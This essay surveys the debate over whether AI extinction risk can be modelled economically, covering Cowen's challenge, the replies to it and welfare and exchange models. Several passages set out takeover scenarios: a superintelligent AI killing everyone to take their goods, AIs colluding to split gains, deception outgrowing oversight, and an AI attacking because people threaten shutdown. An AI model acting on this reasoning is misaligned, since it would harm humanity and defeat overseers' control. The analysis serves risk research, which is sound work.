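# Can AI Doom Be Modelled Economically? The Dispute Between Economists and Rationalist Forecasters

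## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

Since 2023, economists and AI-risk forecasters have argued about whether anyone can model, in the economist's sense, the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, asks the people who fear this outcome for an "actual mathematical model" of how it would happen, like those for COVID or climate change. The forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes him. Some of his critics reply that such a model isn't possible yet, some that the case doesn't need one, and some that one already exists. The answer matters for policy. If the danger is large, governments have reason to spend far more on safety and perhaps to hold the technology back, but if it is negligible, holding the technology back would sacrifice cures and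 growth for no benefit.

### How the subject reached the public

For three years this was mostly an argument among bloggers and academics. Then, on Tuesday 8 September 2026, according to Huamani (2026) for the Associated Press, the researcher Jacob Coxon posted on X that he was resigning from the AI company Anthropic. Coxon, who had also worked at its rival OpenAI, accused the two firms of "gambling with our lives". The post passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared that with the 6.1 million views of a nearly identical resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in May 2024.

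Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. None of this made the claim more likely to be true. Lichtenberg points to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people begin to find a belief plausible because they keep hearing it. He notes that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

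Hubinger's figure is a p(doom), a person's stated probability of AI doom. Such figures mean little without a date and a definition, and press coverage was inconsistent about both. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, gives 10% to 20%, which Axios reported as the chance of extinction and Lichtenberg as the chance of "AI-driven catastrophe". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Hubinger named both an event and a period, the next decade, but the summary at the head of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed the period to "this decade", which leaves about four years. Hinton has said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate, and Harford (2026) agrees in *The problem with P(doom)*.

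### What counts as AI doom

AI doom means human extinction, or the permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by AI. Its permanence separates it from the disasters economists usually study. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian politician, notes that people rebuild after a depression or a war, but nobody is left to rebuild after extinction. Permanent loss of control counts as doom even if some or all people survive. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, treats loss of control and extinction as separate steps. He expects that without better alignment, people would permanently lose control of superintelligence, and adds that most of them could then die.

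Public discussion tends to run together a sudden takeover, a gradual loss of control and an economic crash. A crash is not doom.

In a sudden takeover, a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with human survival or wellbeing) seizes power quickly. It would not need to hate people to do this, because almost any open-ended goal is easier to reach with more energy, more computers and no risk of a shutdown, and people use energy and could shut it down. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith argues that such an AI would need to control mining, chip-making and robot factories to sustain and copy itself without human help. He thinks robotics is still too crude for this to be an immediate worry.

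Humans could also gradually lose control without AI seizing it. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) describe how competition could cause this. A firm that hands its decisions to AI cuts costs and gains market share, and rivals that would rather keep slower human managers have to follow or shrink. Once enough firms and armies have done this, machines make the important decisions, though nobody planned it. Output could grow throughout, so people might see no warning in national income figures.

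The crash scenario is much more familiar. In *AI Risks* (Clark Center Forum, 2026), Duncan Weldon describes fears that investors have overvalued AI companies. The biggest builders of data centres look set to invest around $800 billion in 2026, enough for a reversal to hurt the whole economy. That would be a recession, and even mass unemployment would fall short of doom. The difference matters when people look to markets for evidence. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Cowen tells people worried about AI to buy put options, contracts that pay if an asset's price falls below a set level before a set date. A put would pay in an ordinary crash that threatened no lives, but would be useless if an AI takeover happened too quickly for prices to fall first.

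People could also deliberately use AI to kill on a vast scale, and engineered viruses are at the top of Smith's list of fears. Growiec and Prettner leave misuse and accidents out of their analysis and acknowledge that the total risk is therefore greater than the part they examine.

### What a model can deliver

A formal model is a set of stated assumptions about actors, their goals and their constraints, from which conclusions follow by mathematics. Leigh sketches a small one. Let the chance of extinction, m, depend on A, the stock of dangerous capability, and D, the stock of defences:

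m = m(A, D), where m rises with A and falls with D.

A company keeps much of the profit from adding to A, but it pays the whole cost of adding to D, while the benefit spreads to its rivals, to other countries and to people not yet born. The extra danger from A is an externality, the economists' term for a harm that falls on people other than those who decide. Economists compare the companies' choices with those of a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses what is best for everyone. The planner would choose less A and more D.

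That conclusion needs no numbers, but it assumes that A raises m, so somebody who doubts that more capable AI is more dangerous can reject it. It also doesn't show how large the problem is. To estimate that, economists calibrate a model, which means choosing its numbers so that it matches measured data, but there are no measurements of a human extinction.

A model might deliver any of four things. An epidemic, which is Cowen's own comparison, shows how far apart they are.

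- A *mechanism* is an account of how one thing leads to another. Infected people meet healthy people and pass on the virus. For AI doom, a mechanism would explain why an AI, or the firms that deploy it, would act in ways that end with people dead or powerless.
- A *probability* is the chance of a defined event within a defined time, such as hospitals running out of beds by March, or extinction by 2100.
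- A *value* is how much risk is worth taking for a given benefit, or how much to pay to reduce it. With a virus, that means weighing a lockdown against the deaths it prevents. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2023) describes how AI worriers tend to argue: they ask for your probability, observe that it can't be zero, and conclude that caution must be right. The last step needs a value as well as a probability.
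- A *testable prediction* is something people can check, such as next month's case count. Extinction leaves nobody to do the checking. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for studying superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts), is part of a project that gets round this by forecasting smaller AI disasters too, starting at a thousand deaths. As Harford notes, people can observe those, and they might hold information about the larger risks.

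Cowen wants a model that describes the process by which the world ends and makes predictions that can be tested against data. One commenter on the forum post offered him a report by Joseph Carlsmith, which multiplies the probabilities of successive steps towards catastrophe to get an overall probability. Growiec and Prettner calculate a value instead. All three can fairly claim to have a model of AI doom, but not the kind Cowen asked for.

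### Utility, risk aversion, discounting and the hazard rate

*Utility* is a number for how well off someone is, written u(c) because it depends on consumption, c. An extra $10,000 helps someone living on $10,000 far more than someone living on $1 million, so economists draw utility as a curve that flattens as c rises.

*Risk aversion*, θ, measures how fast utility flattens as consumption rises. The name comes from gambling, because the more the curve bends, the less attractive an even bet becomes. In the standard formula, one more dollar is worth c^(−θ), where c is consumption, so when consumption doubles, the worth of that dollar falls by half if θ is 1 and by three quarters if θ is 2. When θ is above 1, utility also has a ceiling. If today's consumption is 1 and θ is 2, utility is a constant minus 1/c. Doubling consumption then adds 0.5, and multiplying it by a million adds just under 1.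 Somebody with these preferences can gain only a limited amount from the riches AI might bring, but would lose everything they already have if humanity went extinct. Growiec and Prettner apply this to transformative AI, meaning AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people, so that firms could automate all labour. If nobody can reduce the extinction risk to zero, the planner in their model may prefer not to build it. They can overturn that result only by removing the ceiling on utility.

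The *discount rate*, ρ, is the yearly rate at which future wellbeing counts for less than present wellbeing. One life today counts for as much as about 39 billion lives 500 years from now at a rate of 5%, and about 145 at 1%. Leigh thinks few people would accept what the 5% rate implies, though economists commonly use rates of 3% to 5% to compare streams of income.

The *hazard rate*, m, is the chance per year that extinction happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a constant hazard rate of 1%, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A p(doom) needs a date because the hazard rate it implies depends on the period it covers. A 10% chance spread over a century is a hazard of about 0.1% a year. Over a decade, as Hubinger meant it, it is about 1%, and over the four years in the newspaper's summary it would be 2.6%.

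Leigh combines these quantities in a standard formula for welfare, W:

W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

E stands for the expected value, and S_t equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. If consumption and the hazard are constant, the formula simplifies to u/(ρ + m). If ρ is 1%, adding a hazard of 1% a year halves the value of the future, from 100u to 50u. If ρ is 5%, the same hazard reduces it by only one sixth, from 20u to about 16.7u. So two economists who agree on the hazard can still disagree widely about how much it is worth paying to remove it, because they use different values of ρ.

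### Who is arguing

Cowen thinks AI matters. When a friend asked him in 2026 what could stop or significantly slow its advance, he answered "Not much". But he doubts that anyone can foresee where it leads. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-founded, he recommended "radical agnosticism" about specific scenarios and going ahead with the technology anyway.

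Cowen's best-known opponents are rationalist forecasters, the writers and researchers around LessWrong and allied web forums and institutes who put explicit probabilities on AI outcomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, expects superhuman AI built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, objected in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that having no idea what will happen is no reason to think it will be fine. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also replied to Cowen at length, according to Further or Alternatively's *AI risks* (2023).

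Noah Smith broadly agreed with Cowen in that first exchange. He has since become much more worried, mainly because AI systems that could once only talk to people can now write software on their own.

Other economists have built models. Chad Jones of Stanford asks how much extinction risk faster growth would justify, and how much to spend on reducing that risk. Jakub Growiec, in Warsaw, and Klaus Prettner, in Vienna, model similar choices for a planner who faces an AI takeover, and conclude that the world invests alarmingly little in safety. Growiec has gone further on LessWrong than in the paper, calling the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, probably right. Basil Halperin and co-authors study the real interest rate, which is the return on saving after inflation. They reason that people who expected either great riches or an early death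 would save less, which would push the rate up.

A joint statement in July 2026 made economists look more united than they are. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) records that four researchers organised it and that sixteen Nobel laureates were among the first signatories. Within days it had nearly 2,000 signatures, including those of Cowen, Paul Krugman and Daron Acemoglu, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). But the only specific risk in the statement is large-scale job displacement. The statement doesn't mention extinction, so Cowen could sign it without conceding anything to Yudkowsky.

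John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution rejected even that much. On a Cato Institute podcast, he argued that economics is badly suited to studying the effects of completely new technologies, and that anyone who wants to regulate AI should first document a market failure. Leigh tries to identify one in the argument about A and D, but can't show how serious it is without a measured m.

Economists disagree about one another's models too. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once asked Cowen why he didn't accept Jones's model of growth, in which population is the main input. Cowen dismissed it as "far too much a one-factor model" and cited the historical record against it, but there is no such record for testing a model of extinction.

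## The demand for a formal model, and the replies

Cowen objected to the focus on AI risk before he asked for a formal model. In December 2022 he gave a talk at the University of St Andrews about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. He liked much of it but thought it worried too much about AI, because he considered nuclear war the larger risk. A nuclear war probably wouldn't kill everyone, but he expected it to set civilisation back by millennia and leave the survivors helpless against the next disaster, such as an asteroid. He could see a case for stopping AI if someone could stop it in every country at once. Since nobody can, he thought the practical question was whether the United States or China would develop it first, and he wanted it to be the United States.

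In the same talk he was pessimistic about alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Even if it succeeded for 97% of systems, he said, the other 3% could copy themselves and take over. That is a strange argument for a sceptic to make, because it is a reason to expect doom, and it is also close to a formal model. If each powerful system has an independent 3% chance of being dangerous, the chance that all n systems are safe is 0.97^n, or about 74% for ten systems and 5% for a hundred. The calculation leaves out how a dangerous system would defeat everybody else, and within months Cowen was asking other people to supply that step.

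Cowen's March 2023 post on Marginal Revolution was about prediction instead. Nobody foresaw what fire would lead to, or that the printing press would lead to the wars of religion and the books of Lenin and Hitler. He concluded that every specific long-run future is improbable, including extinction. He also thought that people who argue about AI for long enough talk themselves into pessimism, because it is easier to describe the world ending than how everything in it will continue to fit together. He still favoured alignment research, and had funded some through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

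Cowen demanded a model in April, in Marginal Revolution's *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (2023). He asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for the leading refereed paper that uses a formal model or calibration to show a high risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Its answer listed a report on malicious uses of AI and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, with the caveats that the report had no such calibration and the book was not a refereed article. Cowen took this to mean that no such paper existed. He had also asked people who ought to know, and one replied "zero".

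Cowen repeated the complaint in May on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast. "There isn't a single model done," he said, and invited people worried about AI risk to show their assumptions so that others could discuss them. According to the episode's description, which he posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he also thinks they are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

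### What the missing papers show

Cowen complains that nobody has published a model, that no leading journal has refereed one, and that nobody has tested one against data. If the journals turn out to be closed or unfair, he suggests, the writers can put the paper and the referees' reports online. Refereeing would help less here than it usually does, though, because a referee can catch a mistake in the mathematics but is no better able than anyone else to say whether a superhuman AI would want people dead.

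His argument from radical uncertainty is harder to reconcile with the rest. If nobody can foresee even the medium-term effects of a radical technology, then no refereed model can predict them either, and Cowen would have good reason to ignore one if it appeared. His April post suggests a way to resolve this. If the chance of catastrophe is 99%, 80% or even 30%, he writes, somebody should surely be able to model the basic mechanics. On this reading, he is asking for a model only from people who claim to know a lot. The demand then applies to Yudkowsky, who is close to certain, and just about applies to Alexander, whose estimate is 33%. It doesn't obviously apply to somebody who says 5% and means that they can't rule catastrophe out.

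Cowen also asks what a young reader should infer from the absence of papers. The answer depends on how much more likely such papers would be if the danger were real. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 30% chance of somebody publishing a good model by 2023 if the risk was high, and a 10% chance if it was low. Finding no paper would then lower a reader's estimate that the risk is high from 33% to 28%. The drop would be larger if many capable people had tried and failed, but few seem to have tried. In a comment that Cowen reposted on Marginal Revolution (2023), Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, conceded that alignment researchers had been remiss about writing formal papers. He knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case for AI risk. Cowen said that none of this makes the claims of extreme risk wrong.

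### Whether anyone could model it in advance

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that a true warning could fail Cowen's test. In a comment on *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, he imagines going back ten million years and trying to show that the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The animals lived on different continents, and a sloth could crush a chimpanzee in a fight. There was no rising trend in sloth deaths to extrapolate. Anyone making the case would have had to speculate about things like weapons, and Byrnes doubts that Cowen would call the result a mathematical model.

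He is right that no data could have settled the matter, but somebody could still have written down a model. Let N be the number of sloths, r the rate at which they multiply when left alone, H the number of hunters and k the skill of each hunter:

dN/dt = (r − kH)N

The sloths die out if kH stays above r. Ten million years ago k was zero, and nothing in the equation explains why it would rise. Whether an analyst predicted extinction would therefore depend on whether they assumed that apes would learn to hunt large animals. Analysts couldn't use the model to test that assumption, but those who disagreed could use it to see exactly what they disagreed about, and then check whether apes were getting better with tools. This would meet Cowen's request to see the assumptions, but not his request for a test.

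The example is also limited because everyone knows how it ended. People have warned of many disasters that nobody could model and that never happened. Byrnes shows that the lack of a tested model doesn't refute a warning, but someone with a baseless warning could make the same argument.

Another commenter in the thread thought that people could already model one part of the AI story, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself more capable. The commenter compared two loops. In the factory-building game Factorio, mining machines dig up the materials for more mining machines, so their number grows exponentially until they cover all the ore. A compiler, a program that turns code into a form a computer can run, can also improve itself by repeatedly recompiling its own code, searching harder each time for ways to run faster. Each version should be a little better than the last, but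 nobody expects a compiler to take over the world. The two loops differ in how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

The commenter offered $300 for an explicit model of this. It would work out which curves lead to enormous gains in a short time, first with fixed hardware and then with money to buy more, and compare them with the measured rates at which AI systems improve. The commenter added that the model would need more work if it implied that a self-improving AI should have killed everyone in 1982. This is a reasonable test against data. Nobody can test the predicted catastrophe this way, but data on past machines can count against the earlier claim that AI will improve itself explosively.

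### Too simple to need a model, or too uncertain to have one

The case for AI doom is, in brief, that if an AI is far more capable than people and has goals that conflict with theirs, its goals will prevail. Some people think an argument this short gains nothing from equations. Ngo took a similar but more careful position. He doubted that a formal model would explain much, and said his paper was meant to establish power-seeking AI as a credible scientific hypothesis. He thought most people who found it credible would agree that investigating it should be a key priority, whether they put the risk nearer 10% or 90%.

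Ngo is probably right about research. Suppose a research programme would remove one hundredth of the risk and use up 0.01% of what the future is worth if people survive. It is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 1%, so people who put the risk at 10% and people who put it at 90% should both support it. Now suppose a long halt to AI development would remove half of the risk and use up 5% of the value of the future. The halt is worthwhile only if the risk is above 10%, so someone who puts the risk at 90% should strongly favour it and someone who puts it at 10% should be indifferent. Governments are now arguing about measures like the halt, and calling the hypothesis credible isn't enough to settle those arguments.

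The short argument also has disputable steps. It assumes that the AI's goals will conflict with ours, that no group of people and other machines could stop it, and that it would gain more by taking what people have than by trading with them. Economists have long studied the choice between trade and seizure, and someone has since answered Cowen with an exchange model that applies their tools to it. Writing an argument down can show that a seemingly obvious conclusion holds only under certain conditions.

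The opposite objection is that too little is known for a model to mean anything. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* pointed out that nobody knows which technical paths AI will take, whether they lead to AGI, or what goals such a system would have at first and later. The commenter called modelling all that now "pretense of knowledge". The phrase recalls the title of Friedrich Hayek's Nobel lecture, in which he criticised economists for claiming more precision than their subject allows. The objection is awkward for Cowen, who had told his readers in March to let their "inner Hayekian" pull them away from long arguments about AI.

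A small simulation that a reader built in the same discussion shows why the commenter has a point. In it, AI systems become better aligned for a while, then rapidly worse once their skill at deception exceeds people's capacity to oversee them. The reader sent it to Cowen, who by the reader's account agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence. He was right, because the collapse depends on deception overtaking oversight, and the same code could produce a good outcome if someone made oversight grow faster.

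Still, it is an exaggeration to say that a modeller can get any answer. Growiec and Prettner's result depends on the assumed ceiling on utility, so readers know which assumption to argue about. A single run with convenient numbers deserves suspicion, but a modeller who varies the numbers and reports which ones change the result learns something, even without data on extinctions.

### Not knowing, and being safe

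Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that uncertainty about what will happen is no reason not to worry. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, he argues, nobody would have any idea what was going to happen, but it would be absurd to conclude that there was nothing to worry about. He writes that he had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's case, so he tries out several.

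Perhaps Cowen means that inventions have a good record, since none of the hundred or so major ones since people began to farm has killed everyone. Alexander answers that a more intelligent species has also replaced a less intelligent one about a dozen times in the human line, and that the older species disappeared each time. The first list gives a base rate of extinction of about 0%, and the second about 100%. Neither list fits AI very well, because *Homo habilis* didn't design *Homo erectus* and no earlier invention could make its own plans. Anyone who prefers one list needs an argument for it, and Alexander says Cowen hasn't given one.

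Being only one of many possible futures does not make extinction unlikely, because the number of futures depends on how finely they are divided. Someone could list a hundred harmless reasons for the aliens to visit, such as research, missionary work or trading for uranium, and put the danger at 1%, but the list would not change how dangerous the ship is.

Alexander also considers the rule that a claim without proof gets a probability of zero. He compares it to doctors saying, at the start of the COVID pandemic, that there was no evidence the new virus could pass between people, when nobody had yet studied whether it could.

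Alexander's own rule, that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, is weaker than these criticisms. "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone immortal" and "AI changes very little" can't all have a 50% chance, since at most one of them can come true. The answer it gives depends on which statement a person considers first, so the rule has the same fault as counting aliens. Alexander doesn't use it to get his 33%, which he says comes from thinking about the question a lot. He asks Cowen, whose post had called extinction only a "distant possibility", to give a number too.

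Alexander leaves out what may be Cowen's best argument. Cowen anticipated the question of whether anyone would board a plane that might not be able to land, and answered that people can't stay on the ground. He thought slow technological change was ending anyway and American dominance was under strain. People would face radical uncertainty with or without AI, but AI would at least bring more intelligence, help against other existential risks, and a longer American lead over China.

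This argument compares two dangerous futures, so it isn't the fallacy that Alexander describes. But to prefer the future with AI, Cowen has to judge that it is likely to go better, and he had just said that nobody can see that far. He also writes as though the only choices were to go ahead or to turn away. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner looked for a course between "shut it all down" and "just go for it". He compared the situation to the pandemic, when the best policy was to rush to make vaccines, with some precautions in the meantime, rather than to lock down permanently or let the virus spread. He wanted a similar rush to solve alignment.

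### The models people offered, and the bet on Cowen's answer

Several people told Cowen that the formal model he wanted already existed. One suggested Carlsmith's report, but added that Cowen probably wouldn't like it. Cowen had already linked to it at the end of his April post on Marginal Revolution, along with two other papers, one of them co-written by Ngo. He said the three were "not close to counting" but didn't explain why. The person who suggested Carlsmith's report also criticised it for treating doom as a chain in which every step has to happen. Each extra step then lowers the total probability, which makes sense only if there is a single route to disaster.

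Others mentioned quantitative work by Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and David Roodman. Their models estimate when AI might become able to transform the economy and how fast growth might then accelerate. The models use equations and data, but they do not include AI killing people, so someone could accept every number and still expect the transformed economy to be good for humans.

An economist would probably want a model in which the AI companies, the AI systems and the regulators each pursue their own interests, and their interactions determine whether disaster follows. Neither Carlsmith's multiplication nor the growth models provide that, so in 2023 models of AI risk existed, but Cowen's particular request was unmet. The later work of Jones and of Growiec and Prettner looks much more like ordinary economics, but it mainly calculates a value rather than describing a mechanism.

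The dispute led to a bet on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events. A user asked whether Cowen would agree by 15 October 2023 that somebody had developed an "actual mathematical model" of existential risk from AI. The market would resolve to YES only if he publicly acknowledged one by then, so silence or private praise would count as NO. The only response from Cowen reported in *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* was his verdict on the reader's simulation, which wouldn't have been enough for a YES. The bet was about Cowen's opinion, and he could have rejected a good model or accepted a bad one, so neither result would have shown whether the demand was reasonable.

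### Whether good forecasts need a model too

Cowen makes forecasts about AI himself. In March 2023 he expected it to do considerably more good than harm. In April he predicted that the people warning of doom would mostly succeed in giving national security officials more influence over AI. According to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he said in a 2026 keynote that human bottlenecks would limit AI's effect on growth to an increase from about 2% a year to about 2.5%. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that "AI will not bring mass unemployment", though it will change most jobs.

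None of these came with a refereed model. The growth forecast does have a mechanism, since a company can't use a faster machine until its managers, lawyers and customers have adapted. It is also precise. Annual growth of 2.5% instead of 2% would make people about 16% richer after thirty years, which is a pleasant but fairly ordinary future. But the size of the effect depends on how long adaptation remains a bottleneck as AI becomes able to do more of the managers' and lawyers' work, and Cowen asked the other side to write down this sort of assumption.

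Other economists who expect a moderate effect rely on history. On the Cato Institute podcast, Cochrane pointed out that long-run American growth has stayed near 2%, sometimes reaching 3% or 3.5%, through every great invention. That is evidence, but the argument is similar to Alexander's list of inventions, with growth in place of survival. Cochrane at least applies his doubts beyond AI. He dismissed economists' century-long forecasts of climate damage as extraordinarily low in quality, whereas Cowen had held up climate models as an example for AI worriers to follow.

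There are two decent defences of treating the sides differently. The first is that people can check a growth forecast. If growth reaches 10%, Cowen will be wrong in public and can revise his view, but nobody could revise a view about extinction after it happened. His forecast is better science for that reason, but wrongly dismissing the risk of extinction would also do far more harm. The second defence is that people who want the state to restrict what others do should have to justify it. Many economists would agree, and Cochrane certainly does. However, a company that builds a dangerous system also imposes a risk on others without their consent, so anyone who puts the whole burden of proof on the regulators assumes that the system is safe enough.

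Cowen doesn't hold every danger to the standard he set for AI. At St Andrews he said that a major nuclear war was very unlikely in any one year, but that over a thousand years even a tiny annual risk adds up to a good chance of one. He was applying hazard-rate arithmetic to a guess. He had better grounds than the AI forecasters, because nuclear weapons exist and armies have used them. But he had no tested model of what Vladimir Putin would do in Ukraine or whether China would invade Taiwan, and he was right to worry about both anyway.

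### What Cowen has changed since 2023

Cowen has conceded little about extinction, though he never ruled it out. His position has changed most visibly on what people can usefully say about the future. In 2023 he wrote that nobody can predict even the medium-term results of a radical technology, and he told readers to take the plunge. In 2026, by contrast, he signed the economists' joint statement, which says that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and calls for "guardrails and institutions" to steer it. But his view of international rivalry hasn't changed. In March 2026 he wrote a column for The Free Press called "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", on the theme that America's enemies won't slow down even if its own government is tempted to.

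Cowen has also become less attached to the kind of model that economists usually build. In a 2026 monograph he predicts that marginalism will dwindle. Marginalism explains choices by the cost and benefit of one more unit, such as another hour of work, and has been central to economics since the 1870s. New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026) quotes a passage from the monograph's last chapter in which he admires the builders of large language models. He says they ignored the intuitions of linguists and philosophers and ended up with much better models of language than almost anyone had expected. The blogger objects that people don't understand how these systems work, so it is odd to call them a way of understanding language.

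If Cowen now values prediction over assumptions that a person can read, his 2023 request for a formal model looks a little dated. A model that learns from data, as language models do, would be no easier to build, because there are no past human extinctions for it to learn from. Perhaps for that reason, he has since asked for something else. Matthew Yglesias reports in Slow Boring that Cowen has been challenging people who worry about AI to make predictions that an investor could use.

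## Models in which an AI chooses between trade and seizure

A prediction that an investor could use has to start from an account of what a powerful AI would do and why. Economists have a particular reason to want that account, because in most of their models people with different goals do best by trading, even if they don't care about each other. Anyone who expects an AI to kill people therefore has to explain why it wouldn't trade with them instead.

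### The exchange model

The most direct answer to Cowen is *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk*, a LessWrong post written mainly for sceptics with a background in economics. It starts from a model found in almost any graduate textbook. There are n consumers and m goods. Consumer i starts with an amount e_ij of each good j, always wants more of every good, and can trade good j at price p_j. Nobody produces anything. Each consumer buys the best bundle they can afford, and the economy is in equilibrium when the market clears, meaning that consumers want to hold exactly as much of each good as exists.

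The author then makes one of the consumers a superintelligent AI and gives it a choice before trading begins. If it sets k to 1, it kills everyone else and takes their goods. If it sets k to 0, it trades like the others. Its budget is therefore

(1 − k) × (value of its own goods) + k × (value of all the goods).

The theorem is that there is always an equilibrium in which the AI kills everybody, and that no other equilibrium gives the AI higher utility. The first claim holds because, when k is 1, the AI consumes everything, and there are prices at which it wants exactly that amount, so the market clears. The second holds because, when k is 0, the AI can't end up with more of any good than the total, so it can't be better off than when k is 1.

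The post allows for a tie, in which the AI would get everything it wanted through trade and so wouldn't care whether people lived. The post's assumptions rule this out, because the other consumers own something and want to keep some of it, and an AI that always wants more would want that too. Killing everyone is then the only equilibrium, so the theorem could be slightly stronger.

The post's result is less impressive given its assumptions. The attack always succeeds and destroys no goods, and the AI loses nothing by attacking. Because people produce nothing, the AI loses nothing when they die either. The author admits that adding the choice to kill feels almost like cheating. Still, the post gives Cowen some assumptions to argue with, and it shows that economists often assume, without noticing, that nobody can take things by force. Their models end in peaceful trade partly because of this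 assumption, so an economist can't use those models to show that an AI would choose to trade.

### The objections its author expected

Some readers will accept that an AI would gain from killing everybody but doubt that it could. The author agrees that the model doesn't settle this, but worries that an AI able to run many copies of itself would develop far better technology than people have. Economists often expect other AIs to restrain it, as people restrain one another. The author thinks that if each AI wanted people dead, they would find a way to cooperate and divide the gains, especially if only a few companies made the leading systems. That claim needs its own model, because AIs that agree to divide the gains can also cheat each other. But the author fairly argues that anyone who thinks AI will be too weak to kill us should support safeguards to keep it that way.

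The author answers the objection that developers can choose a goal that discourages killing by saying that nobody has yet specified one that is also useful, and that nobody would know how to put it into an AI. The author sees more promise in an AI with limited wants that it could satisfy peacefully, but such an AI might lose out to rivals without those limits. The author proposes that companies should have to show that an agent's goal is safe to optimise. If safe goals are easy to find, as optimists believe, this rule would be very little burden.

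The third objection is that current language models aren't well described as maximising anything. The author agreed, but expected companies to build agents that search for the actions that best serve a goal, and wanted them to promise not to. The companies went ahead anyway, and by 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic had released agents that write software, as the economist Thompson (2025) points out in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*. An agent that pursues a task for several hours is still not a pure maximiser, so the objection has become weaker but retains some force.

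A commenter found what is probably a larger gap. People produce things, and they might have a comparative advantage over the AI in some of them. The AI could then end up with more by leaving people alive, or even by helping them produce more.

### When an attack might fail

The author's first objection and the commenter's point both become easier to assess with numbers. The following example isn't in the post, and its figures are invented. Suppose the AI owns 10 of the 100 units of goods in the world. A successful seizure gives it all 100 and a failed one leaves it with nothing, which has a utility of zero. If q is the chance of success, the AI attacks when

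q × u(100) > u(10), or q > u(10)/u(100).

The threshold depends on how the AI values goods, what it could get by trading, and what a war would destroy.

| AI's utility | Units if it stays peaceful | Units if it wins | It attacks if success is likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Square root | 10 | 100 | 32% |
| Square root, with gains from trade | 40 | 100 | 63% |
| Square root, with a war that destroys half the goods | 10 | 50 | 45% |

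With linear utility, the AI would accept almost a 90% chance of losing everything. An AI maximising the expected number of paperclips would have linear utility if each unit of goods made the same number of paperclips. Square-root utility corresponds to a risk aversion, θ, of one half. If θ were 1 or more, the standard formula would make having nothing infinitely bad, and the AI wouldn't attack unless it was certain to win. Risk aversion makes no difference in the original post, because the AI there isn't gambling.

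Trade helps considerably, but it doesn't make people safe from an AI that is sure of victory. The threshold reaches 100% only when trade would give the AI as much as it would own after winning. In the third row, the AI would have to gain another 60 units from trade to reach that point.

All four rows assume that a peaceful AI gets to keep what it has. If there were instead a 50% chance that people would switch it off and take its goods, the threshold would fall to 5% in the first row and 16% in the second. A very cautious AI would no longer be reliably peaceful, since it would choose whichever course was less likely to leave it with nothing. People who threaten to shut an AI down to make themselves safer could therefore give it a reason to attack.

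### What people would have to offer

A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others would by doing it, even if others are better at it. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein give an example in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), their article on human–AI conflict. Alice, a tax lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, which would cost her $500 in lost earnings. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300, so Alice hires her, even though Alice is twice as fast. The article cites Noah Smith, who has argued that people could keep valuable work for the same reason even if AI were better at everything.

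Alice is short of time, but an AI that can copy itself would more likely be short of chips or energy. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. If it runs out of chips first, it might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use every chip for mathematics. People don't need chips to live, so keeping them alive wouldn't reduce its supply. If it runs out of energy first, the argument for trade fails, because people need energy too. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and let people starve.

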